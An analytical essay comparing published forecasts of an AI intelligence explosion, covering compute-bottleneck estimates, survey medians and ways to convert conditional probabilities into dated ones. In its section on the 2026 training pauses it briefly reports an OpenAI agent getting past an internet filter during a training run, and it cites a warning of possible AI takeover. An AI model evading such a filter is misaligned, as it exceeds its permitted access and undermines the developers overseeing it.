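Erdil and Barnett add that programming libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have automated much of research without dramatically accelerating science. They wrote this before April 2025, and automation has gone much further since. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The objection has held up so far, since Cunningham and colleagues still estimate that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they also think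 it is getting stronger.

### Evidence from AI companies

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. For each, they compared the price of labour relative to computing power with the amount of computing power used per employee. The wage data come from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

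Their first model counts all research computing power equally and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes. The second counts the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

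An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages, and a company then uses five times as much of it per employee. Use has risen by proportionally more than the price has fallen, which implies a σ of 2.3. Suppose also that the company's largest training runs have become ten times as big. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much relative to wages, and the company can run half as many per employee. Experiments per employee have fallen by proportionally much less than their price has risen, which implies a σ of 0.4.

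Neither model is clearly right. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The second has worse data because Whitfill and Wu could not observe research computing power. They assumed it was a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

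Even if the second model is right about the past, AI might change the relationship. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to predict large-scale results from small experiments stays constant. If automated researchers kept getting better at such predictions, they could learn more and more from the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small experiments already work, and they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

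### Replies to the sceptics

The fullest reply is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson. He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI software progress to between about 2 and 100 times its present pace. He finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30. He argues that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop them early and optimise every part of the code. A washing machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities, so he thinks manufacturing data exaggerate the bottleneck. His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could still accept a low maximum.

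He also objects to treating computing power as a weakest link. Researchers could improve AI through small experiments, scaffolding or better data, and only one of these routes has to avoid the bottleneck. The economic estimates also have weaknesses. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and they cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks.

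Davidson also argues that better software lets the same chips run more of the experiments that research needs. Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more computing power as the largest training runs grow. He replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, unless the larger training runs themselves produced much of the measured progress.

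Davidson concludes that bottlenecks are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. Within his preferred range for ρ, the predicted pace of research depends little on the exact value until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But acceleration is much more sensitive to ρ. If r starts at 1.2, the formula predicts that acceleration ends once labour has grown 5.4-fold if ρ is −0.2, or 29-fold if it is −0.1. Forethought's threshold for full automation already involves a 900-fold increase in labour, by which point a ρ of −0.2 would have reduced r from 1.2 to about 0.5.

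Forethought meant its value of 1.2 to apply at full automation, so it may be fairer to start the calculation there. Acceleration would then end after a further threefold increase in labour if ρ is −0.2, or a 14-fold increase if ρ is −0.1. Even a mild bottleneck could therefore stop acceleration early. This would matter less for an explosion defined by compression, because research could still be about ten times as fast as before automation.

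### When progress depends on larger training runs

Computing power could also limit progress by capping the size of training runs, even if researchers could run all the experiments they needed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

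Most of that gain came from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Much of the software progress measured over the same period may therefore have come from using a few old ideas in larger runs, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips. This is another reason to doubt historical estimates of r. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

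Ho does not think this settles the question. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments larger than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Better data may explain much of past progress instead, and capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. He also thinks software has been progressing about tenfold a year, well above the threefold rate used in some estimates of r, and the faster rate would raise those estimates. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence.

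### What the probabilities assume

Ho gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year if AI research is automated. Davidson gives 10% to 40% for nearly the same event. Erdil gives about 10% in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), but for a different event.

| Forecaster | Probability | What has to happen | Full automation | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
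| Davidson, Forethought | 10% to 40% | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year | Assumed | No additional hardware needed |
| Ho, Epoch AI | About 15% | Software improves 100,000-fold in a year | Assumed | No condition stated |
| Erdil | About 10% | Algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months, by April 2035 | Not assumed | Stock grows no more than twofold |

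Erdil's condition on chips is easy to meet. If the stock of chips grows three- to fourfold a year, it doubles in six to eight months, so a burst of a few months would qualify even if companies kept buying chips at the usual rate. His event also requires less progress than the other two. Three months at ten times the usual pace would produce two and a half years of algorithmic progress. Under Forethought's assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress, that equals 15 months of overall progress, compared with about five years for a 100,000-fold gain.

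The 10% is low partly because it includes the chance that automation does not arrive in time. Erdil thinks there is about a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years, and he does not expect AI research to be much easier to automate. If the event he forecasts requires automated AI research, and that also has a 30% chance, his 10% implies a probability of about a third once automation has arrived. If AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other remote work, the implied probability is lower.

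He also says a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if his arguments against it failed. Those arguments are that research is hard to automate, that computing power and data are bottlenecks, and that some innovations work only at large scale. Davidson and his co-authors also put the chance that software progress would accelerate at about 50%, so the two sides disagree more about automation and bottlenecks than about diminishing returns.

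### When the supply of chips can grow

Steady growth in the stock of chips can keep software progress from fizzling out, but it does not create lasting acceleration alone. In Forethought's equation, with labour and computing power weighted equally, λ at 0.6, r at 0.8 and the effective limit ignored, progress would keep slowing if the stock of chips were fixed. If the stock tripled every year, software would settle at about 13 doublings a year, roughly three times its recent pace. Software and chips together would then produce a steady two years or so of progress per year. With r at 0.5 instead, software would settle at about three doublings a year, slightly slower than today.

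When r is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if computing power also grows at an increasing rate. AI could cause this by designing better chips or helping to build more of them. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 0.8 doublings of software and 0.3 doublings of chip performance. Neither improvement would be enough on its own to make progress accelerate. But the amount of AI labour depends on software multiplied by computing power, so each doubling of effort brings 1.1 doublings of labour, and progress accelerates.

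*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors that make one another more productive. The paper also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues build on this work with models that turn the condition into a calculation. They multiply the elasticities (each the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%) along each loop, add up the loops, and check whether the total exceeds 1.

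In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure comes from one set of assumptions and has no probability attached. The simulation also cannot show that software alone would have been enough, because the other sectors and the economic loop contribute to the result.

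Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill do give probabilities for different combinations of loops, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict:

| Loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% |

Allowing AI to improve and produce chips raises the chance of accelerating progress from 50% to 90%. The chance that software alone would suffice remains 50%, so the other 40 percentage points come from cases in which software would not have been enough, assuming that a loop that can accelerate alone can also do so with help from the others. The 90% also applies to a slower process. Davidson and colleagues expect that an explosion that needs all three loops, including new factories, would accelerate eventually.

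Erdil and Barnett hold a version of this view. They expect AI to automate work across the whole economy and the extra output to pay for more chips, data and infrastructure. They think economic growth could become at least ten times as fast as it is today. Erdil's 10% probability of a software-driven acceleration is therefore compatible with a much higher probability of some kind of explosion.

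## What do forecasts that assume nothing measure?

An unconditional forecast should allow for everything that could prevent the event, including slow research, a war, a new law or a company's decision to stop. Few published forecasts about an intelligence explosion do this. Many forecast automated research instead, and others depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote the number.

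### Acceleration from any cause

METR's pilot survey, published in August 2025, comes closest to an unconditional forecast of an explosion. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it would in six years at the 2018–2024 pace. The question has no condition about automation, chips or policy, so the answers should also account for a possible pause in training.

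Extra chips count towards the threshold, but respondents did not expect them to determine whether it is reached. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up. If hardware keeps growing at its usual rate and has supplied half of past progress, as Forethought assumes, software would have to progress five times as fast as before to triple the overall pace, compared with six times as fast if hardware were fixed. Counting hardware therefore makes the threshold only slightly easier to reach, unless hardware growth itself accelerates.

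The deadline is more restrictive. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of January 2027, so a steady threefold pace would also have to begin by then. If growth stayed at its 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, the following year would have to bring five years' worth of growth at that pace. If it stayed there until mid-2028, the last six months would have to bring four and a half years' worth, nine times the old pace. Someone certain that progress would triple in speed in January 2028, and go no faster, should have answered 0%.

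METR also asked for the same probability under several assumptions about what AI could do by 2027:

| Assumption | 8 experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some are much more sceptical |

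The assumption about month-long projects hardly changes the experts' median. A single person who gave these answers might think such projects make little difference to the pace of progress, or might already be almost sure that AI will manage them. If that person gave acceleration a 2% chance without AI managing such projects, the answers would imply 97% confidence that it will. Anyone who gives 20% overall and more than 50% if the panel agrees, as in the last row, must think the panel is less than 40% likely to agree.

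Group medians do not have to follow these rules, because different people can supply the middle answers in different rows. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one person changing their answer can move it. METR warns that some of its combined figures are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts qualified through technical research in AI or experience forecasting its progress, and METR does not consider them representative of AI experts in general.

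The experts and superforecasters may not have had the same event in mind. METR defines growth in effective compute as the extra computing power the earlier model's algorithms would have needed to match the later model, with about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so the definition relies on a hypothetical expert panel's judgment of the models' relative economic value. METR found signs in the written answers that participants understood the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, while the superforecasters were split on this.

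### Forecasts of automation alone

Other forecasts estimate only the probability of automated AI research, which Forethought's model assumes. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Jack Clark gave a probability of about 60% for automated AI research by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027, but only as an answer to someone pressing him for a number. Clark works at Anthropic, but he based the forecast mainly on public information.

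He first describes the event as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", with no human involvement in the research. Near the end of the essay, he describes it as a frontier model that can train a successor version of itself. The second description may be a lower bar, because training a successor could mean carrying out a known recipe without help, while building one could include deciding what kind of system to make and finding the ideas it needs.

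Clark's evidence fits the lower bar better. In CORE-Bench, AI systems try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the accompanying code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On an Anthropic test of making a small training program run faster, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 52 times. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. AI did less well at fine-tuning small models. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions made by human specialists scored 51%. Clark concludes that AI may already be able to automate all of AI engineering, but he is unsure how much of AI research it can automate.

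He also thinks AI could keep improving itself without radical new ideas, but more slowly. The event he forecasts could therefore happen without an explosion, and he treats the two as separate questions. He co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on what would happen if automation did trigger an explosion.

Being able to automate research is also different from having automated it. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Both of Clark's descriptions are about what AI can do, while Forethought's 57% is for a company that has handed over its research to AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking AI's ability through tests, and actual automation through records such as researcher headcount and how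 researchers spend their time.

Half of Clark's 60% probability of automation falls in 2028, when less than a year would remain before the deadline. An explosion that took a full year after automation would then finish too late to count. If automation has not arrived by the end of 2027, his figures imply a 43% chance that it arrives in 2028 (0.3 divided by 0.7).

Forecasts about the mechanism of an explosion do not necessarily give the probability that one will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a late-2025 survey designed around the idea that AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities. The published highlights cover indirect signs, such as benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centre capacity. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems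 would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

That is a serious underestimate of progress in coding, although a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The underestimate is much weaker evidence about an explosion, because AI could exceed every forecast of its coding ability while experiments still held up research. The hiring forecasts are even harder to interpret, because some respondents attributed low junior hiring to the wider economy rather than AI.

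### Conditions inside the question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them when AGI would arrive. The headline answer from the experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is a median of 2050. But the institute had first asked for the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and then for the year if it did. The median expert gave 80% to the first question, so every date has to be scaled down:

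| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | With nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the unconditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, which implies a chance of about 40% by 2047.

The right-hand column is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. Suppose three experts give 50%, 80% and 90% for arrival before 2100, and, if it arrives by then, 90%, 30% and 50% respectively for arrival by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 45%, 24% and 45%, with a median of 45%. An exact figure requires both answers from each expert.

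The event being forecast was that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AI research is only one of these occupations, so AI might automate it years before meeting the definition. The dates also don't indicate the pace of progress, since AGI could arrive in 2050 after either decades of steady progress or a sudden explosion in 2049.

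The panel's dates may be too late. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still open. One result can't show how far off a forecast for 2050 is, but like the coding result, it suggests that AI is progressing faster than the panel expected.

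The forecasting group Sentinel uses a different condition. It asks when superintelligence would arrive if there were no catastrophe and no government or self-imposed slowdown. Its median is 2039, 11 years before the expert panel's median for AGI, even though Sentinel requires AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Different forecasters may account for most of the gap, but the expert panel was also free to allow for a slowdown.

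The August 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project similarly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Quoted without that assumption, the dates look like unconditional forecasts. In November the group published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites as *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If the update makes the same assumption, its title describes what would happen if nobody slowed AI development.

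The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the group about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year not far below 50%. Assuming "we do nothing to slow down", he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He writes that the timelines become longer if companies or governments limit the pace.

Some forecasters have a reason to leave slowdowns out of their forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause. Christiano is warning of what will happen on the current course, so if people heeded him and the takeover never came, that would not show he had been wrong about the danger.

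### What the pauses of 2026 change

Developers did not move as fast as was technically feasible in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Later in September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during a training run. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

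Pauses this short barely affect a forecast measured in years. By late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. A longer pause would matter more, especially for near deadlines. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a slowdown, an explosion has no chance of happening by the end of 2026, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. The forecaster also sees a 40% chance of a pause that delays everything by one year. The overall probabilities are then:

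- by the end of 2027: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%
- by the end of 2028: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%

The first figure falls by 20 percentage points and the second by only eight. The calculation assumes the pause changes only the date. If companies kept adding chips during the pause, the explosion that followed could be faster.

The reasons for the pauses matter more than their length. OpenAI's September pause followed unexpected behaviour by an AI agent. Such incidents could become more common as AI does more research with less supervision, so a pause may be most likely just when an explosion is about to start. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an explosion would happen by some date if nobody intervened, and that developers would pause for long enough to prevent it in 60% of those cases and would never pause otherwise. The chance of an explosion is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The overall chance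 of a pause is 30%, but multiplying 50% by the remaining 70% gives 35%, which is too high because all the pauses fall in cases where an explosion was coming.

Companies that see a rival close to automating research might instead become less willing to stop, in which case pauses would mostly happen when little was at stake. The events of 2026 show that leading developers will accept short delays, but provide little evidence about whether they would give up a lead for a year.

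Clark published his forecast before these pauses. He writes that if automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. A long pause could also explain the delay, so his 60% seems to be mainly about what is technically possible. The respondents to METR's survey also answered before the pauses, but their question was about what would actually happen, so they had to allow for a slowdown.

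What is paused also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a later survey that asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. A company barred from releasing a model could still use it for its own research, where the feedback loop operates. The probability of restricted releases therefore cannot be used as the probability that the no-slowdown assumption fails. Limits on development would be more relevant. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published data on how well its models predict text after their main training run and has proposed using this as a measure for pacing AI progress.

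### Opinions about the argument

The largest survey to cover an intelligence explosion asked how likely an argument for one was to be broadly correct, rather than how likely an explosion was. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, using almost the same questions as in 2016 and 2022. Some of them read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Given five probability bands for the argument being broadly correct, slightly more than half of these respondents chose "about even chance" (41% to 60%) or higher.

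If exactly half of the respondents chose the middle band or higher, the average probability could be anywhere from about 20% (half at 0% and the rest at 41%) to 70% (half at 40% and the rest at 100%). Reporting this result as a probability of about 50% would therefore be wrong.

Even the average would be a probability that the argument is right, not the probability of the event. The argument begins with "if", and its conclusion is only that the loop "could" have this effect. A researcher might be 70% confident in it but see only a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all research and development by 2035. Even if "could" meant "would", this route to faster progress would have at most a 14% chance of starting by then. The argument also concerns technological progress in general and does not hold computing power fixed, so someone could accept it and still expect software alone to fall short.

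The survey's forecasts of human-level AI assume that science continues undisrupted, another condition that is easy to overlook. They also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The survey was conducted in October 2023, when AI wrote very little of the code at AI companies, so respondents had almost no experience of the feedback loop they were judging.

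The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists in 2030 would say that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, and later corrected the mistake. Two experts can both answer 23% and still disagree about how likely a majority for rapid progress is. One may be sure that 23% of panellists will choose it, which rules out a majority. The other may see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will, which gives a majority a 23% chance.

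## How can two estimates be put on the same basis?

Two probabilities are directly comparable only if they use the same assumptions, computing power, outcome, date and kind of number. No two rows of this table match on all five.

| Figure | Assumed | Computing power | Outcome | Date or window | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey: 8% and 20% | Nothing | Free to grow, and counted | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | Before 2029 | Medians of 10 superforecasters and 8 experts |
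| Erdil: about 10% | Nothing | Stock of chips grows no more than twofold | Algorithmic progress ten times as fast for at least a few months | By April 2035 | Credence |
| Forecasting Research Institute: about 40% | Nothing | Free to grow | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | By 2050 | Product of two medians |
| Clark: about 60% | Nothing stated | Free to grow | Automated AI research | By the end of 2028 | Credence |
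| Tadepalli: 49% | AI does a growing share of research, but never all | Fixed | Self-sustaining acceleration | None | Share of model runs |
| Lifland: 30% and 60% | An automated coder | Free to grow | Superintelligence | Within one and three years | Credence |
| AI 2027: about 50% | A superhuman coder | Training compute stops growing | Superintelligence | Within 13 months | Share of model runs |
| Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill: about 50% | Automated software research | No contribution from chips | Accelerating progress | None | Credence |
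| Forethought: 57% and 18% | Full automation, no pauses | Fixed | At least 3 and 10 years of AI progress within one year | Clock starts at automation | Share of model runs |
| Ho: about 15% | Automated AI research | No condition stated | Software improves 100,000-fold | Within one year | Credence |

Only the two figures in the first row can be compared directly, because METR's experts and superforecasters answered the same question. Unless the groups understood it differently, the gap between 20% and 8% is a real difference of opinion. On the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, experts also tend to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree.

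Any other pair takes four steps:

1. Write out each figure as a sentence that states all five choices.
2. Choose one event and one date or time window for both.
3. Convert the figures, changing one choice at a time.
4. List every number and assumption that the conversion added.

In 57% of Forethought's model runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, assuming that AI fully automates AI research, nobody pauses the work and computing power stays constant. In May 2026, Clark estimated about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028.

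This step catches mistakes that are easy to make when comparing only the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list METR's 8% to 20% and Clark's 60% together as evidence in favour of self-sustaining acceleration. But Clark's figure is for automation, and someone could accept it while giving acceleration only an 8% chance.

The best event to use for both estimates depends on the reader's purpose. Anyone planning for the next few years needs the probability that the event happens by a given date. A probability conditional on automation is better for comparing two people's views of the feedback loop, because it sets aside their disagreement about when automation will arrive.

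### From a conditional figure to a dated one

Clark's 60% supplies the chance of automation by the end of 2028, and Forethought's 57% the chance that an explosion follows. Allowing one year for the explosion gives:

0.60 × 0.57 ≈ 34% for an explosion completed by the end of 2029

The same 57% gives a lower result with the expert panel's dates for AGI:

0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 23% for an explosion completed by 2051

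The second figure is lower even though it allows over twenty more years. Since both calculations use 57%, the whole gap comes from their different dates for automation. The gap is wider when both estimates cover the same period. The panel's forecasts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2028 is at most 20%. The probability of an explosion by the end of 2029 is then at most 0.20 × 0.57, or 11%, using the panel's dates, compared with 34% using Clark's.

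The deadline of one year after automation is slightly too early. Forethought counts a run as a success if any twelve-month period contains three years of progress, and in some runs that period starts well after automation. In a rough calculation with p at 0.3 and the effective limit 11 years away, about 54% of runs succeed in the first twelve months after automation. Using 54% instead of 57% lowers the 34% figure to 32%.

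Longer windows need more care. Suppose an automated coder has a 20% chance of arriving at the end of each of 2027, 2028 and 2029. Lifland gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of that milestone and 60% within three, so assume 45% within two. The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is then:

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 27%

Multiplying the 60% chance of an automated coder by the 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of its arrival would give 36%. That is too high for superintelligence by the end of 2030, because a coder that arrives at the end of 2029 leaves only one year instead of three.

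### What the product leaves out

The 34% is based on treating Clark's milestone and Forethought's as the same event. For a company with 1,000 researchers, Forethought's 900-fold increase in cognitive labour is equivalent to having 900,000 researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run today if the systems were good enough. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) a day, and a day of research work takes about 500,000 tokens. That is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

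So quantity is unlikely to be the problem, although this calculation leaves no computing power for experiments. The problem could be quality, because a model that can train a successor may still be worse than human researchers at finding new ideas. Clark expects a demonstration within a year or two with a model behind the frontier, which would be even further from Forethought's threshold.

The product also ignores pauses, which Forethought rules out by assumption, and any explosion that starts before full automation. It also assumes that early automation is just as likely to lead to an explosion as late automation. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time, using illustrative numbers:

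| Change | Explosion by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only 70% of the cases that meet Clark's description also meet Forethought's | 24% |
| A 20% chance of a pause long enough to prevent the explosion | 27% |
| A 65% chance of an explosion after automation this early | 39% |
| A 5% chance of an explosion without full automation | 36% |
| All four changes | 25% |

Growth in the supply of chips would raise these figures if the common event allowed extra chips to contribute.

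The date matters even more for the 23% figure. Forethought reduces r to account for earlier software progress. If that reduction continued beyond 2030, r would fall from 1.2 to zero by about 2044. Software would then have no room left to improve, so the 57% could not apply to automation in the late 2040s. Slower software progress would postpone that point, but there is little reason to think the figure would still be exactly 57% in 2050.

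### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Someone who doesn't know how the date of automation affects the chance of an explosion can still calculate limits. Suppose automation is certain to happen eventually, it arrives by the end of 2028 in 60% of cases, and an explosion follows in 57% of all cases.

- If the 43% of cases without an explosion all involve early automation, early automation leads to an explosion in only 60% − 43% = 17% of cases.
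- If the 57% of cases with an explosion all involve early automation, the figure is 57%.

The 34% lies between these extremes. For the AGI forecast, the range is 6% to 40%. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives a 46% chance of AGI followed by an explosion and a 34% chance of AGI without one. If all the cases without an explosion fell before 2050, they would account for 34 of the 40 percentage points for AGI by 2050, leaving 6 for AGI followed by an explosion. This calculation assumes that AGI and automated AI research arrive together and that neither arrives after 2100.

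Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range. If early automation is at least as likely to lead to an explosion as late automation, the product is a lower bound, and the first range narrows to 34–57%. The AI Futures Project's simulations support this assumption. Clark's view that uncreative AI would improve itself more slowly counts against it, because the earliest automated researchers might be the least creative.

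### What a low dated forecast implies

The same calculation can run in reverse. Let P be the dated forecast, a the chance that automation comes early enough to affect it, and q the chance of the event if automation does not. The implied conditional probability is:

(P − q × (1 − a)) / a

With q at zero, METR's two medians imply the following:

| Chance that automation comes early enough | Implied by the superforecasters' 8% | Implied by the experts' 20% |
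|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | Impossible |
| 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 30% | 27% | 67% |
| 60% | 13% | 33% |

A forecast of 8% may therefore reflect strong doubts about either an explosion or early automation. The "impossible" entry shows that anyone who gives acceleration a 20% chance, and thinks it requires automation, must give early automation at least a 20% chance.

Clark's 30% estimate for automation by the end of 2027 fits the third row. If growth kept its old pace until automation arrived at the very end of that year, 2028 would need five years' growth, with about four and a half coming from software and the rest from new chips. Forethought's model gives a 57% chance of three years' progress in one year and an 18% chance of ten, so the chance of four and a half must lie between those figures.

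The superforecasters' implied 27% is within this range, but the experts' 67% is above it. Someone who accepted both Clark's 30% and the experts' 20% would therefore assign a higher probability to an explosion following automation than Forethought's model does, even though 20% sounds low.

The result is sensitive to q, the chance of acceleration without automation. If q were 3%, the 27% would fall to 20% and the 67% to 60%. METR's respondents answered in 2025, before much of the evidence Clark used was available, so they may have thought automation by 2027 less likely than he did.

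### Converting between definitions

A model that includes both outcomes can show how their probabilities are related. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of ten years of progress within one year of full automation, and a reader wants the corresponding chance of three years of progress. Forethought's main model gives 18% for ten years and 57% for three, which makes three years about 3.2 times as likely. Multiplying the forecaster's 30% by this ratio gives 95%.

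The ratio between the two probabilities changes with the model's inputs, so a fixed ratio shouldn't be used to convert one into the other. A better method is to adjust the inputs until the model reproduces the forecaster's 30%, then read off the other probability. Forethought's variant that starts from today's AI comes close: with higher returns and a more distant limit, it gives 32% for ten years and 59% for three. A forecaster who reached 30% for these reasons should give about 59%, not the 95% implied by a fixed ratio. A forecaster who reached 30% by expecting a larger initial speed-up would need different inputs, so it helps to know the reasoning behind a forecast.

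Sometimes the available numbers give only a range. Ho's 15% is for a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, equivalent to about five years of AI progress. Forethought's published figures place its model's probability of the same improvement between 18% and 57%. Ho's estimate is therefore lower than the model's, but the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 42 percentage points.

Some outcomes can be ranked by likelihood without a model. Software that reached infinity in finite time would pass every compression threshold on the way, so reaching infinity can't be more likely than ten years of progress within one year. METR's event requires six years' growth in two years, so at least one of those years must contain at least three years' growth. Three years' growth within one year is therefore at least as likely as METR's event, provided that both definitions count added chips and use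 the same past pace.

The probability of self-sustaining acceleration is an upper limit on the probability of an explosion only if an explosion requires such acceleration, as Chan and colleagues claim. An explosion driven by a large initial speed-up from added chips would be an exception to that claim.

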